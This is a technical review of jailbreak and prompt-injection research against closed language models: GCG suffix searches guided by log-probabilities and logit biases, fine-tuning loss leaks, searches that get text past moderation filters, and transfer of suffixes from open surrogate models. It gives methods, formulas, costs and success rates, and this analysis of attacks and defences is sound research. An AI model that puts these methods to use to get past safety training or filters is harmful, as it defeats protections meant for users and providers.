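If a toy network's first layer multiplies its input by 3 and its second multiplies the result by −0.5, an input of 2 becomes 6 and then −3, and the gradient is 3 × −0.5 = −1.5. Someone who sees only the input 2 and the output −3 can't tell this network from one that subtracts 5, whose gradient is +1.

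An outsider can estimate the gradient of a function with continuous inputs by changing the input slightly and measuring the change in output. But text allows only whole-token swaps, and testing one swap measures only the effect of that swap.

A provider could run the backward pass on its own servers and return the gradient without releasing the weights, but few ordinary users would have a use for it.

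### What else is hidden

The loss depends on the whole prompt, including the application's instructions and the markers around the user's turn. An attacker reproducing a closed model's behaviour on a local model has to guess this text, but one who measures the loss through the interface doesn't, because the provider inserts it before running the model. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) is about recovering a hidden prompt from the token probabilities that an interface returns. The risk of such a leak gives providers another reason to withhold these probabilities.

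The tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, causes a different problem. The attacker sends text, and the provider's tokeniser may split it into different tokens from those the search chose. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the search picks "abc" and "def", but the tokeniser splits "abcdef" into "abcd" and "ef". Hayase and colleagues solved this by re-tokenising every candidate before scoring it, with no noticeable loss of success. Some closed models' tokenisers are also public. Google's Gemini models, for instance, share theirs with the open Gemma 2 models.

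Separate filters are harder to deal with because the main model's loss doesn't reflect them. Many providers run other models that check the prompt, the answer or both (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026, *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*). A suffix can make the main model very likely to comply and still fail because a filter replaces the answer with a refusal.

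### Measuring the loss is enough to search

GCG uses the gradient only to propose swaps and the measured loss to choose among them, a division that *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also makes. Hayase and colleagues separated the two jobs in an experiment with two versions of Vicuna, trying to make the 7-billion-parameter version write exact harmful strings. The attack succeeded 79.1% of the time when that model both ranked the swaps and supplied the loss, and 38.8% of the time when the 13-billion-parameter version ranked the swaps and the smaller one supplied only the loss. So a good ranking helped a great deal in this case, but the attack also needed the target's own loss, since ordinary GCG run entirely on the larger model never succeeded on the smaller one.

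Hayase and colleagues then dropped the ranking altogether and compensated by allocating the tests better. GCG spreads its 512 tests over all 20 positions, or about 26 for each. Their method first tests one random replacement at every position, then uses the remaining tests where the loss fell most. With the gradient, this needed about half as many loss measurements as the original GCG, and with random replacements it still outperformed the original by about 30%.

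If that 30% means 30% fewer measurements, the improved search needs about 50 measurements with the gradient and 70 without it for every 100 the original needs. So losing the gradient made the search about 40% longer when the goal was to make this model output exact strings, a modest increase for an attacker who can measure the loss easily.

### Searching with reported probabilities

Some interfaces return *log-probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it chose and to a few alternatives. Adding these up over a target string gives the negative of the token-forcing loss, but the target's tokens are usually too unlikely to appear among the alternatives.

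In early 2024, OpenAI's interface reported the top five tokens at each position and also let users add a bias $b$ to the score of any token. Hayase and colleagues raised the target token's score until it entered the list, then worked out what its probability would have been without the bias:

$$p = \frac{p_b}{e^{b}(1 - p_b) + p_b}$$

Suppose a token has a probability of $p_b = 0.5$ with a bias of $b = 6.9$, which makes $e^b$ about 1,000. Its true probability is then 0.5 / (500 + 0.5), or about 0.001.

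They used this measurement to attack GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. In each round, a small open model ranked 8,192 swaps, and the attacker sent only the best 32 to OpenAI. With a budget of 20 cents per string, the attack got the model to output 86.0% of 574 harmful strings exactly, and the whole experiment cost $80.

Much of that success came from the starting prompt, which repeated the target string. Because the model tended to continue repetitions, this prompt produced 28% of the strings without any search. From random starting prompts, the search succeeded on only 2 of the first 20 strings. The experiment shows that an attacker could steer a closed model's exact output, but it is weaker evidence that an attacker could get past a refusal.

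OpenAI stopped returning probabilities for prompt text around September 2023, which made the bias trick necessary. In March 2024 it also stopped the bias from affecting the reported probabilities. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* describes a slower method that still worked after this change. The user searches for the smallest bias that makes the target token the model's first choice. This bias equals the gap between the target's log-probability and that of the original first choice. Each query halves the remaining range, so finding the gap to within 0.01 in a range of 20 takes about 11 queries.

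In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) used the probability of a single token instead of the gradient. They placed each request in a long hand-written template that pushes the model towards agreeing, which is often enough to bring "Sure" into the 20 most likely first tokens. They then randomly changed a few neighbouring tokens in a 25-token suffix and kept the change if "Sure" became more likely. They repeated this step up to 10,000 times per run.

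The table gives success rates on 50 AdvBench requests, counting only answers that GPT-4 scored 10 out of 10. The search started from a suffix that had worked on an easier request, as in the attack by Jia and colleagues.

| Model | Template alone | Template and search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 96% |
| GPT-4o, with its own template | 72% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 100% |

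How much the search contributed varied from model to model. It did nearly all the work on Llama 2, while a person had already done most of it on GPT-4o by rewriting the template. (The standard template scored 0% on GPT-4o, and adding a random search to it barely helped.)

The measurements were also noisy. Identical queries to GPT-4 Turbo returned different log-probabilities even at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, so a swap could look better by chance. This slowed the search but didn't stop it. Hayase and colleagues saw similar noise on GPT-3.5, but its standard deviation was only 0.068 in the loss, while the best and worst prompts they were keeping at any time usually differed in loss by at least 3.

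Claude models returned no log-probabilities, so Andriushchenko and colleagues could not run the search on them. But withholding log-probabilities does little good if users can write the opening that the search was meant to force, and Anthropic's interface at the time let them write the first words of the model's answer. With the template and an affirmative opening, the attack had a 100% success rate on all six Claude models tested, as judged by GPT-4, which wrongly counted several harmless answers from Claude 2.1 as successes.

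Scores from a safety filter can also guide a search. OpenAI's moderation service took a text and returned a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm. Hayase and colleagues used the sum of these scores as the loss and searched for one suffix that would get any harmful string past the filter. After 2,000 requests, each carrying up to 32 texts, they found a 20-token suffix that got 99.2% of 554 new strings past the filter, though about a third of the strings in the full dataset passed without a suffix.

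OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists a shutdown date of October 2025 for that moderation model, and September or October 2026 for the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions used in these experiments.

### Who still returns probabilities in 2026

Anthropic does not appear to return log-probabilities. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide for developers who use OpenAI's software with Claude, lists requests for log-probabilities and token biases as ignored, and the log-probability field in responses as always empty. Claude 4.7 and later models also reject any temperature below 1, so an attacker can't make the model always choose its most likely token. The resulting randomness adds noise to any search that relies on the text alone.

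Google returned log-probabilities for some Gemini models and then stopped. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked whether their absence from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash was a bug. Someone replied that it was intended and that log-probabilities "are no longer returned for 3.X models". The thread doesn't identify this person as a Google employee, but an error message in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, confirms that the interface rejected requests for log-probabilities for two of the Gemini 3 models.

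OpenAI's position is less clear. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a forum thread from spring 2026, developers tested several models with reasoning turned off. GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 all returned the log-probability of each token they generated. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five alternatives per position, but on GPT-5.2 and 5.4, requests for two or more alternatives crashed in at least some of the tests. Other GPT-5 models rejected requests for log-probabilities with the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". These are users' tests, not OpenAI policy, and they don't cover GPT-6.

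The alternatives matter because, without them, an attacker gets no direct information about a target that the model did not write. If the model refuses, the attacker learns only how likely the opening of the refusal was. A fall in that probability hints at progress, but the model may just have become more likely to refuse in different words.

Reasoning makes measurement harder still. A reasoning model writes a long hidden text $r$ before its answer, so the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a sum over everything the model might have thought first:

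$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)$$

Each query samples one reasoning trace $r$. Even if the interface reported the answer's log-probability, that value would depend on the sampled trace and might be very different on the next query. The search methods of 2024 relied on models that answered without reasoning first.

### The loss from a fine-tuning service

Several providers let customers *fine-tune* a closed model, which means training it further on their own examples. The customer uploads pairs of prompts and desired answers, and the service reports the training loss so the customer can follow progress. This loss measures how unlikely the model was to produce the desired answer, which is the information a suffix search needs.

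Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Fun-tuning*, used it to build prompt injections for Google's Gemini models. Training normally changes the weights $\theta$ after each example:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how much training changes the weights. When $\eta$ is close to zero, the weights barely change, but the service still reports a loss for every example. The attacker can pair one candidate prompt with the target string in each example. Google's servers computed a gradient with respect to the weights each time, but the attacker never received it.

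The reported training losses were a noisy signal. Labunets and colleagues compared them with log-probabilities from another Google service and concluded that each was roughly the target's loss plus an unknown amount that depended on the prompt. A candidate could therefore look better only because this amount was smaller. The effect was negligible for long targets, but for short ones the candidate with the lowest reported loss was usually among the best few of ten, though not always the best. The losses were also returned in shuffled order, but the order was the same for every job of a given size, so the researchers could largely reconstruct it.

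They tested the attack on 40 injections from Purple Llama, a security benchmark from Meta. Each injection was an instruction hidden in a document or piece of code that the model was processing for a user. The attacker kept the instruction and optimised 20 tokens on either side of it. An attack failed if the answer mentioned the hidden instruction, since this would alert the user.

As a control, the researchers ran the same algorithm with random numbers in place of the reported losses.

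| Model | Original injection | Random numbers | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |

The control is important because almost half of the improvement did not come from the loss. On Gemini 1.0 Pro, using random numbers in place of the loss raised the success rate by 19 percentage points, and using the reported loss added another 21. The random attack did well partly because the attacker tried 45 variants of each injection and counted the best one. The attack that used the loss had the same advantage, so the 21-point difference is good evidence that the loss contained useful information.

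The attack was weakest on injections that sent the user to a fake password page, where it succeeded about 10% of the time on one model and 20% on the other. Labunets and colleagues suspect that Google had trained the models to resist phishing.

The researchers told Google about the problem in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google raised the minimum learning rate from about $10^{-45}$ to $10^{-3}$ and required batches of at least four examples. Under these limits, a training job changes the model as it runs, and each reported loss covers at least four examples, so the attacker can't tell which candidate did well. OpenAI began enforcing a higher minimum learning rate around January 2025, before the researchers had reported anything to it.

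Much of this access has since disappeared. According to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, no model in the API has supported fine-tuning since May 2025, when Google retired a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* still describes fine-tuning on the company's enterprise platform. That platform accepted learning rates as low as $10^{-45}$ when Labunets and colleagues examined it, but they could not recheck this in April 2025.

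OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new organisations on May 7, 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Neither company's notice mentions attacks. The withdrawals reduce the risk, but that doesn't show that the companies acted because of it.

### What the limits cost ordinary developers

Labunets and colleagues describe a trade-off between security and usefulness. A high minimum learning rate blocks the attack but also rules out some legitimate choices. Developers choose the rate to suit the size of their dataset, and a low one often makes training more stable. Because fine-tuning is expensive for providers, making it less useful could undermine the case for offering it.

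Losing log-probabilities affects more people. Developers commonly have a model sort messages into categories and use the log-probabilities to identify uncertain cases to send to a person. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer describes using the probability of the chosen label as a "lightweight" measure of confidence, but it came back empty whenever the answer had to follow a fixed format. Another developer asks in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* for another way to score confidence. The developer whose Gemini requests stopped working was also running a classifier, which had worked until that day.

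Without log-probabilities, a developer can still estimate how likely the model is to give each label, for example by asking it the same question 20 times and counting how often each label comes up. This takes 20 times as many queries as reading one log-probability, and the estimate is rougher.

Providers can compromise by returning probabilities but limiting how often, as Google seems to have done. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a developer reports reaching the daily maximum after three calls. A limit that low would stop a token search, but it also made the feature useless to the developer. A limit of a few hundred calls a day would allow some testing and still block a 10,000-step run from one account, though not necessarily a more efficient search.

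### Searching with text alone

An attacker who gets only text from a model can still look for a signal in it to guide the attack. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) does this by questioning the target model itself. The method worked against GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 3.5, and the paper suggests that more capable models can sometimes be easier to attack this way. Log-probabilities still helped. In the paper's experiments with adversarial images, they substantially raised success rates on every model that provided them, reaching 87.7% on GPT-4o mini.

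Limbach and colleagues instead train a separate attacker model. It writes short prompts, the target answers them, and a judge scores the answers for harmfulness. Training then makes the attacker model more likely to write prompts like those that scored well. This requires gradients only from the attacker model, so filters around the target don't prevent computing them. The method outperformed earlier attacks on GLM-5.3-Flash, a reasoning model that they reached through an interface with an undisclosed filter. They found that automated judges overestimated success rates by up to 213% compared with human reviewers, but the attack still beat the strongest alternative when people judged the answers.

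Both methods are closer to TAP and PAIR, which rewrite the prompt based on the target's answers, than to GCG. Neither gives the attacker GCG's control over exact wording.

### How many queries a search would take

A standard GCG run measures the loss of 256,000 candidates. If an attacker had to send each one to a provider in a 100-token prompt, at one query per second and an illustrative price of $1 per million input tokens, the run would take about three days and cost about $26 in input tokens.

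If the attacker needs only the probability of the first token, one query per candidate is enough, and the run takes 71 hours and 25.6 million input tokens, which cost about $26. If the target has 16 tokens and each needs its own query, as in the method of Hayase and colleagues, the run takes 4.1 million queries, 47 days and about $410. If the attacker must also find each probability by adjusting a bias 11 times, the run takes 45 million queries and well over a year. Each restriction on the interface multiplies the work, even if it doesn't make the search impossible. Nurlanov and colleagues' random search would face the same problem, since it needs the model's scores for the whole target and uses about as many measurements as GCG.

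The attacks that researchers actually ran on closed models used far fewer:

| Attack | Signal from the closed model | Measurements per run |
|---|---|---|
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | Log-probability of one token | Up to 10,000 |
| Hayase and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Loss on the whole target | About 650 |
| Labunets and colleagues | Reported training loss | 90,000, in 90 jobs |
| Limbach and colleagues | Text only | 512 |

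The reported costs were low. Fine-tuning on Gemini was free at the time, and Labunets and colleagues spent less than $10 in total on checking the answers. Time was a bigger obstacle, since one attack took about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers never reached a limit on the number of requests, and one would have had little effect because each job carried 1,000 candidates.

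The bigger risk for an attacker is probably detection. Limbach and colleagues note that an attack that sends many queries may be flagged. A token search produces distinctive traffic: thousands of prompts that differ by a token or two, contain gibberish and are mostly refused. A provider can link them to an account and suspend it. The fine-tuning attack was less conspicuous because its jobs looked ordinary to the provider. Outsiders can't easily tell how reliably providers catch either kind of attack. An attacker with open weights avoids this risk because the failed attempts never leave the attacker's own computer.

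## Whether suffixes found on open models work on closed ones

An attacker can run the whole search on an open-weight model, the *surrogate*, and send only the finished suffix to the closed model. If this worked reliably, keeping the weights private would give almost no protection against gradient-guided attacks. In 2023 the method worked often on GPT-3.5, sometimes on GPT-4 and almost never on Claude 2. In 2026 Hofer and colleagues reported that suffixes from a small Qwen model succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

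### What the attacker gains and gives up

The open surrogate model supplies exact losses and gradients, and the closed model's provider doesn't see the search. The closed model may receive only one query for each harmful request. The suffix is sent as text, so the two models don't need the same tokeniser.

An attacker who optimizes a suffix on a surrogate model gets no feedback from the target. GCG keeps a swap because it lowers the surrogate's loss, but the same swap may affect the target quite differently. The fine-tuning attack on Gemini avoided this problem by measuring the target's own loss. The lack of feedback can make an attack fail when the target must output an exact string, which is a stricter requirement than a jailbreak has. Hayase and colleagues found this when they ran GCG on one Vicuna model to attack another.

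Studies calculate transfer rates over different sets of suffixes. Suppose a suffix search succeeds on the surrogate for half of all requests, and 30% of those suffixes also work on the target, while none of the failed ones do. A study that tests every suffix will report a transfer rate of 15%, and one that tests only the suffixes that worked on the surrogate will report 30%.

### The 2023 results

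Zou and colleagues made three universal suffixes using 25 training requests. They optimised two of them on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, and the third on those models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They then tested the suffixes on closed models with 388 other requests. The table shows the percentage each model answered.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
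|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request, asking for an answer that starts "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined into one | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Success with any of these suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

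The highest attack success rates for a single short suffix were 47.4% on GPT-3.5, 34.5% on GPT-4 and 1.8% on Claude 2, but the same suffix was not the best on all three models. The one that did best on GPT-3.5 had a 29.1% success rate on GPT-4. An attacker would have had to try several suffixes to find the best one for each model.

The last row counts a request as broken if any of four prompts worked: the three suffixes or the long one that joined them. (Another passage of the paper gives 53.6% for GPT-4 instead of 46.9%.) Extra tries helped less on GPT-4 than one might expect. If three of the prompts had succeeded independently, at 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2%, at least one would have worked on

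$$1 - (1 - 0.345)(1 - 0.291)(1 - 0.242) \approx 65\%$$

of requests. All four together managed 46.9%. The suffixes must have tended to work on the same requests, so success on GPT-4 depended a good deal on what the attacker asked for.

The attack had more chances to succeed on PaLM 2, a Google model, than on the others. The researchers sampled eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied, so the 66.0% success rate on PaLM 2 allows up to 32 tries per request.

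Claude 2's low score may be partly due to a filter that Anthropic's chat website seemed to run on prompts before they reached the model. Anthropic's API did not seem to run this filter.

GPT-3.5 probably scored high because Vicuna's developers trained their model on conversations with ChatGPT, which makes it a rough copy of GPT-3.5. Adversarial images transfer much better between a classifier and a copy trained on its outputs than between unrelated classifiers, and Zou and colleagues suspected the same effect here. They proposed testing this with surrogates trained on the outputs of other closed models. In one of their charts, suffixes from Llama models trained on Claude's outputs did better than the alternatives, but the chart averages over several closed models, so it doesn't show whether the suffixes did especially well on Claude.

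Over a 500-step run, success on the closed models rose during the first half, while the surrogates' loss was falling fast, then declined as the loss levelled off. This suggests that the later swaps exploited quirks of the surrogates. An attacker who keeps the suffix with the lowest loss may therefore keep one that transfers less well than an earlier one. For the same reason, a more powerful optimiser won't necessarily produce suffixes that transfer better.

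The researchers told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the attack before publishing and expected their examples to stop working. The percentages are for the models as they were in mid-2023.

### Three runs on thirteen models

The 2023 paper left the impression that one could make a suffix on a small open model and use it almost anywhere. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested this on 13 open models. They used the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco as surrogates, but ran each search three times and reported the average. Their judge was Llama-Guard, a model that Meta trained to detect harmful content. They also subtracted the success rate without a suffix:

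$$\Delta\text{ASR} = \max(0,\ \text{ASR}_{\text{with suffix}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{without suffix}})$$

This matters for a model that answers some harmful requests without a suffix. If it answers 30% without one and 35% with one, the suffix accounts for only five percentage points of the 35%.

Some suffixes transferred to the open models Guanaco 7B and MPT-7B-Chat. For Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B, the average gain was zero. The test was fairly lenient because it used the same 25 requests as the search, but it was also strict because the researchers cut answers off after 64 tokens, which may have hidden some harmful content from the judge.

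The models that resisted best had gone through preference optimisation for safety, whereas Vicuna, Guanaco and MPT had only learned from example answers. OpenChat-3.5 is an exception, because it resisted the transferred suffixes without this safety training.

Meade and colleagues next used the six preference-optimised models as surrogates, alone and in pairs. The resulting suffixes didn't transfer consistently either, not even between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, which come from the same developer and share a tokeniser.

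Much of this failure arose because the suffixes were already weak on the open models they were optimised on. Suffixes optimised on Llama 2 13B raised that model's rate of harmful answers by only four percentage points on average. Of three suffixes optimised on both Llama 2 models together, two got no harmful answers from either. In 2023, by contrast, a single search on Llama 2 7B had produced a universal suffix with a success rate of 84% on new requests.

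Meade and colleagues' results describe the whole attack, including the search, for someone who runs it a few times. They report that GCG doesn't find transferable suffixes in most runs, and that a suffix found on one set of surrogate models doesn't work on most other models. They don't rule out that transferable suffixes exist. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but found little transfer to GPT-4.

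### The best of fifty suffixes

*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports nearly the opposite, finding that a suffix from ordinary GCG can transfer even when the search used a single model and a single request. The best of 50 suffixes made on Llama 2 worked on 92% of harmful requests to that model. The same set included suffixes that worked on 86% of requests to Mistral, 56% to Vicuna and 50% to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

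These findings conflict less than they seem to, because one study averages three suffixes and the other picks the best of 50. If one suffix in 20 transfers well, the chance of finding at least one that does is $1 - 0.95^3 = 14\%$ with three suffixes and $1 - 0.95^{50} = 92\%$ with 50. The same method tested on the same models would therefore usually appear to fail in the first study and succeed in the second.

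For an attacker, the best suffix matters more than the average. Fifty full GCG runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, at 15 minutes each, would take about half a day. Trying all 50 suffixes on ten requests then takes 500 queries to the closed model, far fewer than a search through its interface would need. The attacker has to make those queries because a low loss on the surrogate isn't enough to tell which suffix will transfer.

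The same paper also adds a term to GCG's loss, which normally only pushes the model toward a target string. The new term is meant to switch off the internal feature that makes a model refuse. On Llama 3, this raised the success rate from 2% to over 56%. The resulting suffixes worked on 86% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 36% to GPT-4 and 22% to GPT-4o, without access to token probabilities.

A proposed explanation is that some suffixes disable refusal itself, which different models may implement in similar ways. Cakar and colleagues had much less success with a related loss, which almost never made Llama 2 comply. However, they made only one suffix per method and stopped after 200 steps.

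### A hundred tries per request

The effect of repeated tries is even larger in *SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026). The researchers trained a small generator on 1,686 suffixes that earlier researchers had made with GCG on Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. It learns what successful suffixes look like and produces new ones without searching. Generating 100 suffixes takes about 0.04 seconds, compared with six minutes for one GCG run in the same study.

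SALSA succeeded on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45% to GPT-4o, but the attacker tried 100 suffixes on each request and counted a success if any of them worked. Rajput and Subramanyam also varied the number of suffixes on Llama 2 13B. The last column below shows the success rate expected if each try had an independent 5% chance of working.

| Suffixes tried per request | Reported success | Expected at 5% per try |
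|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

Up to 25 tries, the reported figures are close to what repetition alone would produce. Beyond 25, they are lower than repetition would produce, probably because some requests are harder than others. A typical SALSA suffix is therefore weak, and the 96% comes from using many of them.

On GPT-4o, succeeding on 45% of requests within 100 tries corresponds to a success rate of about 0.6% per try if all requests are equally hard. If some are harder than others, the average success rate per try is higher.

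Repetition alone might account for part of this, since it made Llama 2 answer half the harmful requests in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues. A fair control for SALSA would also try the plain request 100 times, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

Queries are cheap, so an attacker may not care whether success comes from one good suffix or 100 poor ones. But most of the poor ones fail, and sending them to the closed model gives up some of the secrecy that made the surrogate attractive.

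The choice of surrogates greatly affected the results of a rival generator, AmpleGCG-Plus. When trained on suffixes from Llama 2 13B alone, it succeeded on 1% of requests to GPT-4o. Adding suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco raised this to 22%. Rajput and Subramanyam credit SALSA's 45% to its mix of three model families, and AmpleGCG-Plus's improvement is consistent with this. Vicuna's relationship to ChatGPT could also explain the improvement, although SALSA did well on GPT-4o without suffixes from Vicuna.

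### What the judge counts

Part of the disagreement comes from how the judges score replies. When Zou and colleagues sent GPT-4 the three suffixes joined together, it often failed to interpret the prompt and returned a request for clarification. A judge that only checks for stock refusals would count that reply as a successful attack.

Meade and colleagues say the 2023 study used a judge of this sort, although the study itself defines success as a reasonable attempt to carry out the request. Replacing that judge with Llama-Guard could explain part of the drop in measured transfer.

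Success rates can differ even between AI judges. On a second set of requests to Llama 2 13B, SALSA scored 85% with one AI judge and 97% with another, while a different attack in the same comparison scored 28% and 65%. A gap that large could change the conclusion of a transfer study.

The choice of target model matters at least as much. Every study that tried GPT-3.5 found substantial transfer, whatever its judge or number of tries. Studies disagree about GPT-4 and about open models trained with preference optimisation. A study that includes many of these models will conclude that suffixes rarely transfer, while one that focuses on Vicuna, Mistral and GPT-3.5 will conclude that they often do.

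### Closed models from 2025

Hofer and colleagues avoid the problem of judges in their prompt-injection tests by using software to check the results. They tested GCG injections optimised on Qwen3-4B, without changing them, on seven other models, using 20 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal.

| Target | Injection made for one task | Universal injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the surrogate) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
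| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The injections kept much of their effect on larger models from the same family, even one with almost 60 times as many parameters. They nearly always failed on models from other developers.

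Universal injections, which have to work across many tasks, transferred better than injections made for one task. On Qwen3-32B, universal injections kept 76% of their original success rate, while single-task injections kept 40%. Universal injections probably rely less on the details of one prompt, and may therefore rely less on the details of one model.

Both sets of numbers are probably somewhat too high. The researchers used only tasks on which the attack had worked at least sometimes on the surrogate. Each injection also contained the attacker's instruction in plain English between the optimised tokens. On Qwen3-4B, that instruction alone succeeded about 25% of the time in messaging tasks and 20% in banking tasks. Some of the successes on the larger Qwen models may therefore have happened without any help from the optimised tokens.

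Suffixes from other models failed on GPT-5 partly because the models differ and partly because GPT-5 was hard to attack. Even TAP, which attacked GPT-5 directly, rarely succeeded.

Transfer within the Qwen family was weaker in the compute study by Ehghaghi and colleagues. They optimised jailbreak suffixes on one open model and tried them on Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed target. The attack succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. Success rose over the first few search steps and then levelled off, so more steps on the open model would probably have added little.

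The paper is inconsistent about which surrogate it used. The description of the set-up lists an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, while the results, tables and figures all list the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The surrogate was probably Qwen, because the paper's efficiency figures imply that a transferred attack took roughly 30 TFLOPs per request, which is much closer to the figure for attacking Qwen directly (about 40) than to the one for attacking Tulu (over 500). This comparison is valid only if the 30 TFLOPs include the search on the surrogate.

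It is also unclear how much of the 15% the suffixes caused. Ehghaghi and colleagues don't report how often Qwen3-8B answers the same requests without a suffix, and each request got up to ten tries. If the rate without suffixes was 10%, the suffixes added only five percentage points. The searches were very short, so suffixes from a full GCG run might transfer better.

### Readable endings on GPT-5

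One surrogate attack did work on GPT-5, but unlike GCG, it doesn't compute a gradient over the vocabulary. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2026) add a short, grammatical ending to the request. The search extends the ending a few tokens at a time and considers only tokens to which a language model gives a high probability at that point. It accepts any answer with the intended meaning, not just one that begins with a fixed phrase. An enhanced version, SRA+, uses Vicuna 7B as a surrogate to guide the search.

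The table shows success rates on HarmBench requests.

| Attack | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 16.3% | 0% |
| Transferred GCG suffix | 31.3% | 0% |
| TAP | 43.3% | 0% |
| SRA | 44.3% | 1.7% |
| SRA+ | 46.7% | 18.7% |

A transferred GCG suffix raised the attack success rate on GPT-4.1, a closed model released in 2025, by 15 percentage points over the plain request. Such suffixes had no effect on GPT-5.

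SRA+ succeeded on 1.7% of requests to GPT-5 when it added one token at a time, and on between 16% and 19% when it added two, four or eight. Lian and colleagues think that longer pieces preserve meaning better, and that meaning, unlike gibberish, carries over between models. This fits the poor results of GCG suffixes on GPT-5 and the study by Hofer and colleagues, in which universal readable injections broke some of GPT-5's tasks.

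Transfer may not explain all of the 18.7% success rate. SRA+ searches for up to 2,500 iterations and stops once a candidate produces a harmful answer. If it checked candidates against GPT-5's answers, the attacker had many tries and direct feedback from the target. The result is strong evidence of transfer only if the search relied on Vicuna's answers.

GPT-5 itself may have complied more often than the table suggests. The tests ran through Microsoft's Azure service, which adds a separate content filter. Lian and colleagues report that in many cases the model began a harmful answer and the filter then blocked it, so the attack still failed.

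None of these studies tested a closed model released in 2026. The hardest target in *SALSA* was GPT-4o, from 2024.

### Do similar models share weaknesses?

Transfer seems to work best between related models, such as Vicuna and GPT-3.5 or the members of the Qwen3 family. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tests whether similarity between models explains this. It compares 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, which gives 380 surrogate-target pairs.

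They measured similarity with 10,000 harmless prompts. Each model turns a prompt into a list of activations, and for each prompt the researchers found the 100 others with the closest activations. Let $G$ be the set of all such neighbour pairs in one model and $G'$ the set in another. The similarity is the share of pairs that the models have in common:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

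If 60 of each prompt's 100 neighbours are the same in both models, each prompt contributes 60 shared pairs out of 140 distinct ones, and the similarity is 60/140, or about 0.43. The measure can compare models with different numbers of activations, and it doesn't involve refusals, because all the prompts are harmless.

Angell and colleagues combined 33 known jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts. Every model answered each prompt ten times, and an AI judge scored each answer between 0 and 1. A prompt's *strength* on a model is the average of its ten scores. The prompt succeeds if the highest score is at least 0.5. A prompt with nine scores of 0 and one of 0.8 therefore succeeds, although its strength is only 0.08.

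The researchers then measured how well a prompt's strength on the surrogate predicts its success on the target, using a standard metric called AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that worked on the target was stronger on the surrogate than a randomly chosen one that failed. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the surrogate predicts success no better than chance, and 1 means that it ranks every prompt that worked above every one that failed.

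The prediction was good for every pair of very similar models, but for only some less similar pairs. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, it improved fairly steadily with similarity.

This supports the idea that models with similar internal representations have similar weaknesses, but it doesn't settle the question for GCG suffixes. The 33 strategies came from a fixed list and weren't optimised on the surrogate. A search that runs for hundreds of steps on one model can find weaknesses peculiar to it, as the decline in transfer during long runs suggests. AUROC also measures only how well the surrogate ranks the prompts, so it could be perfect even if almost none of them broke the target.

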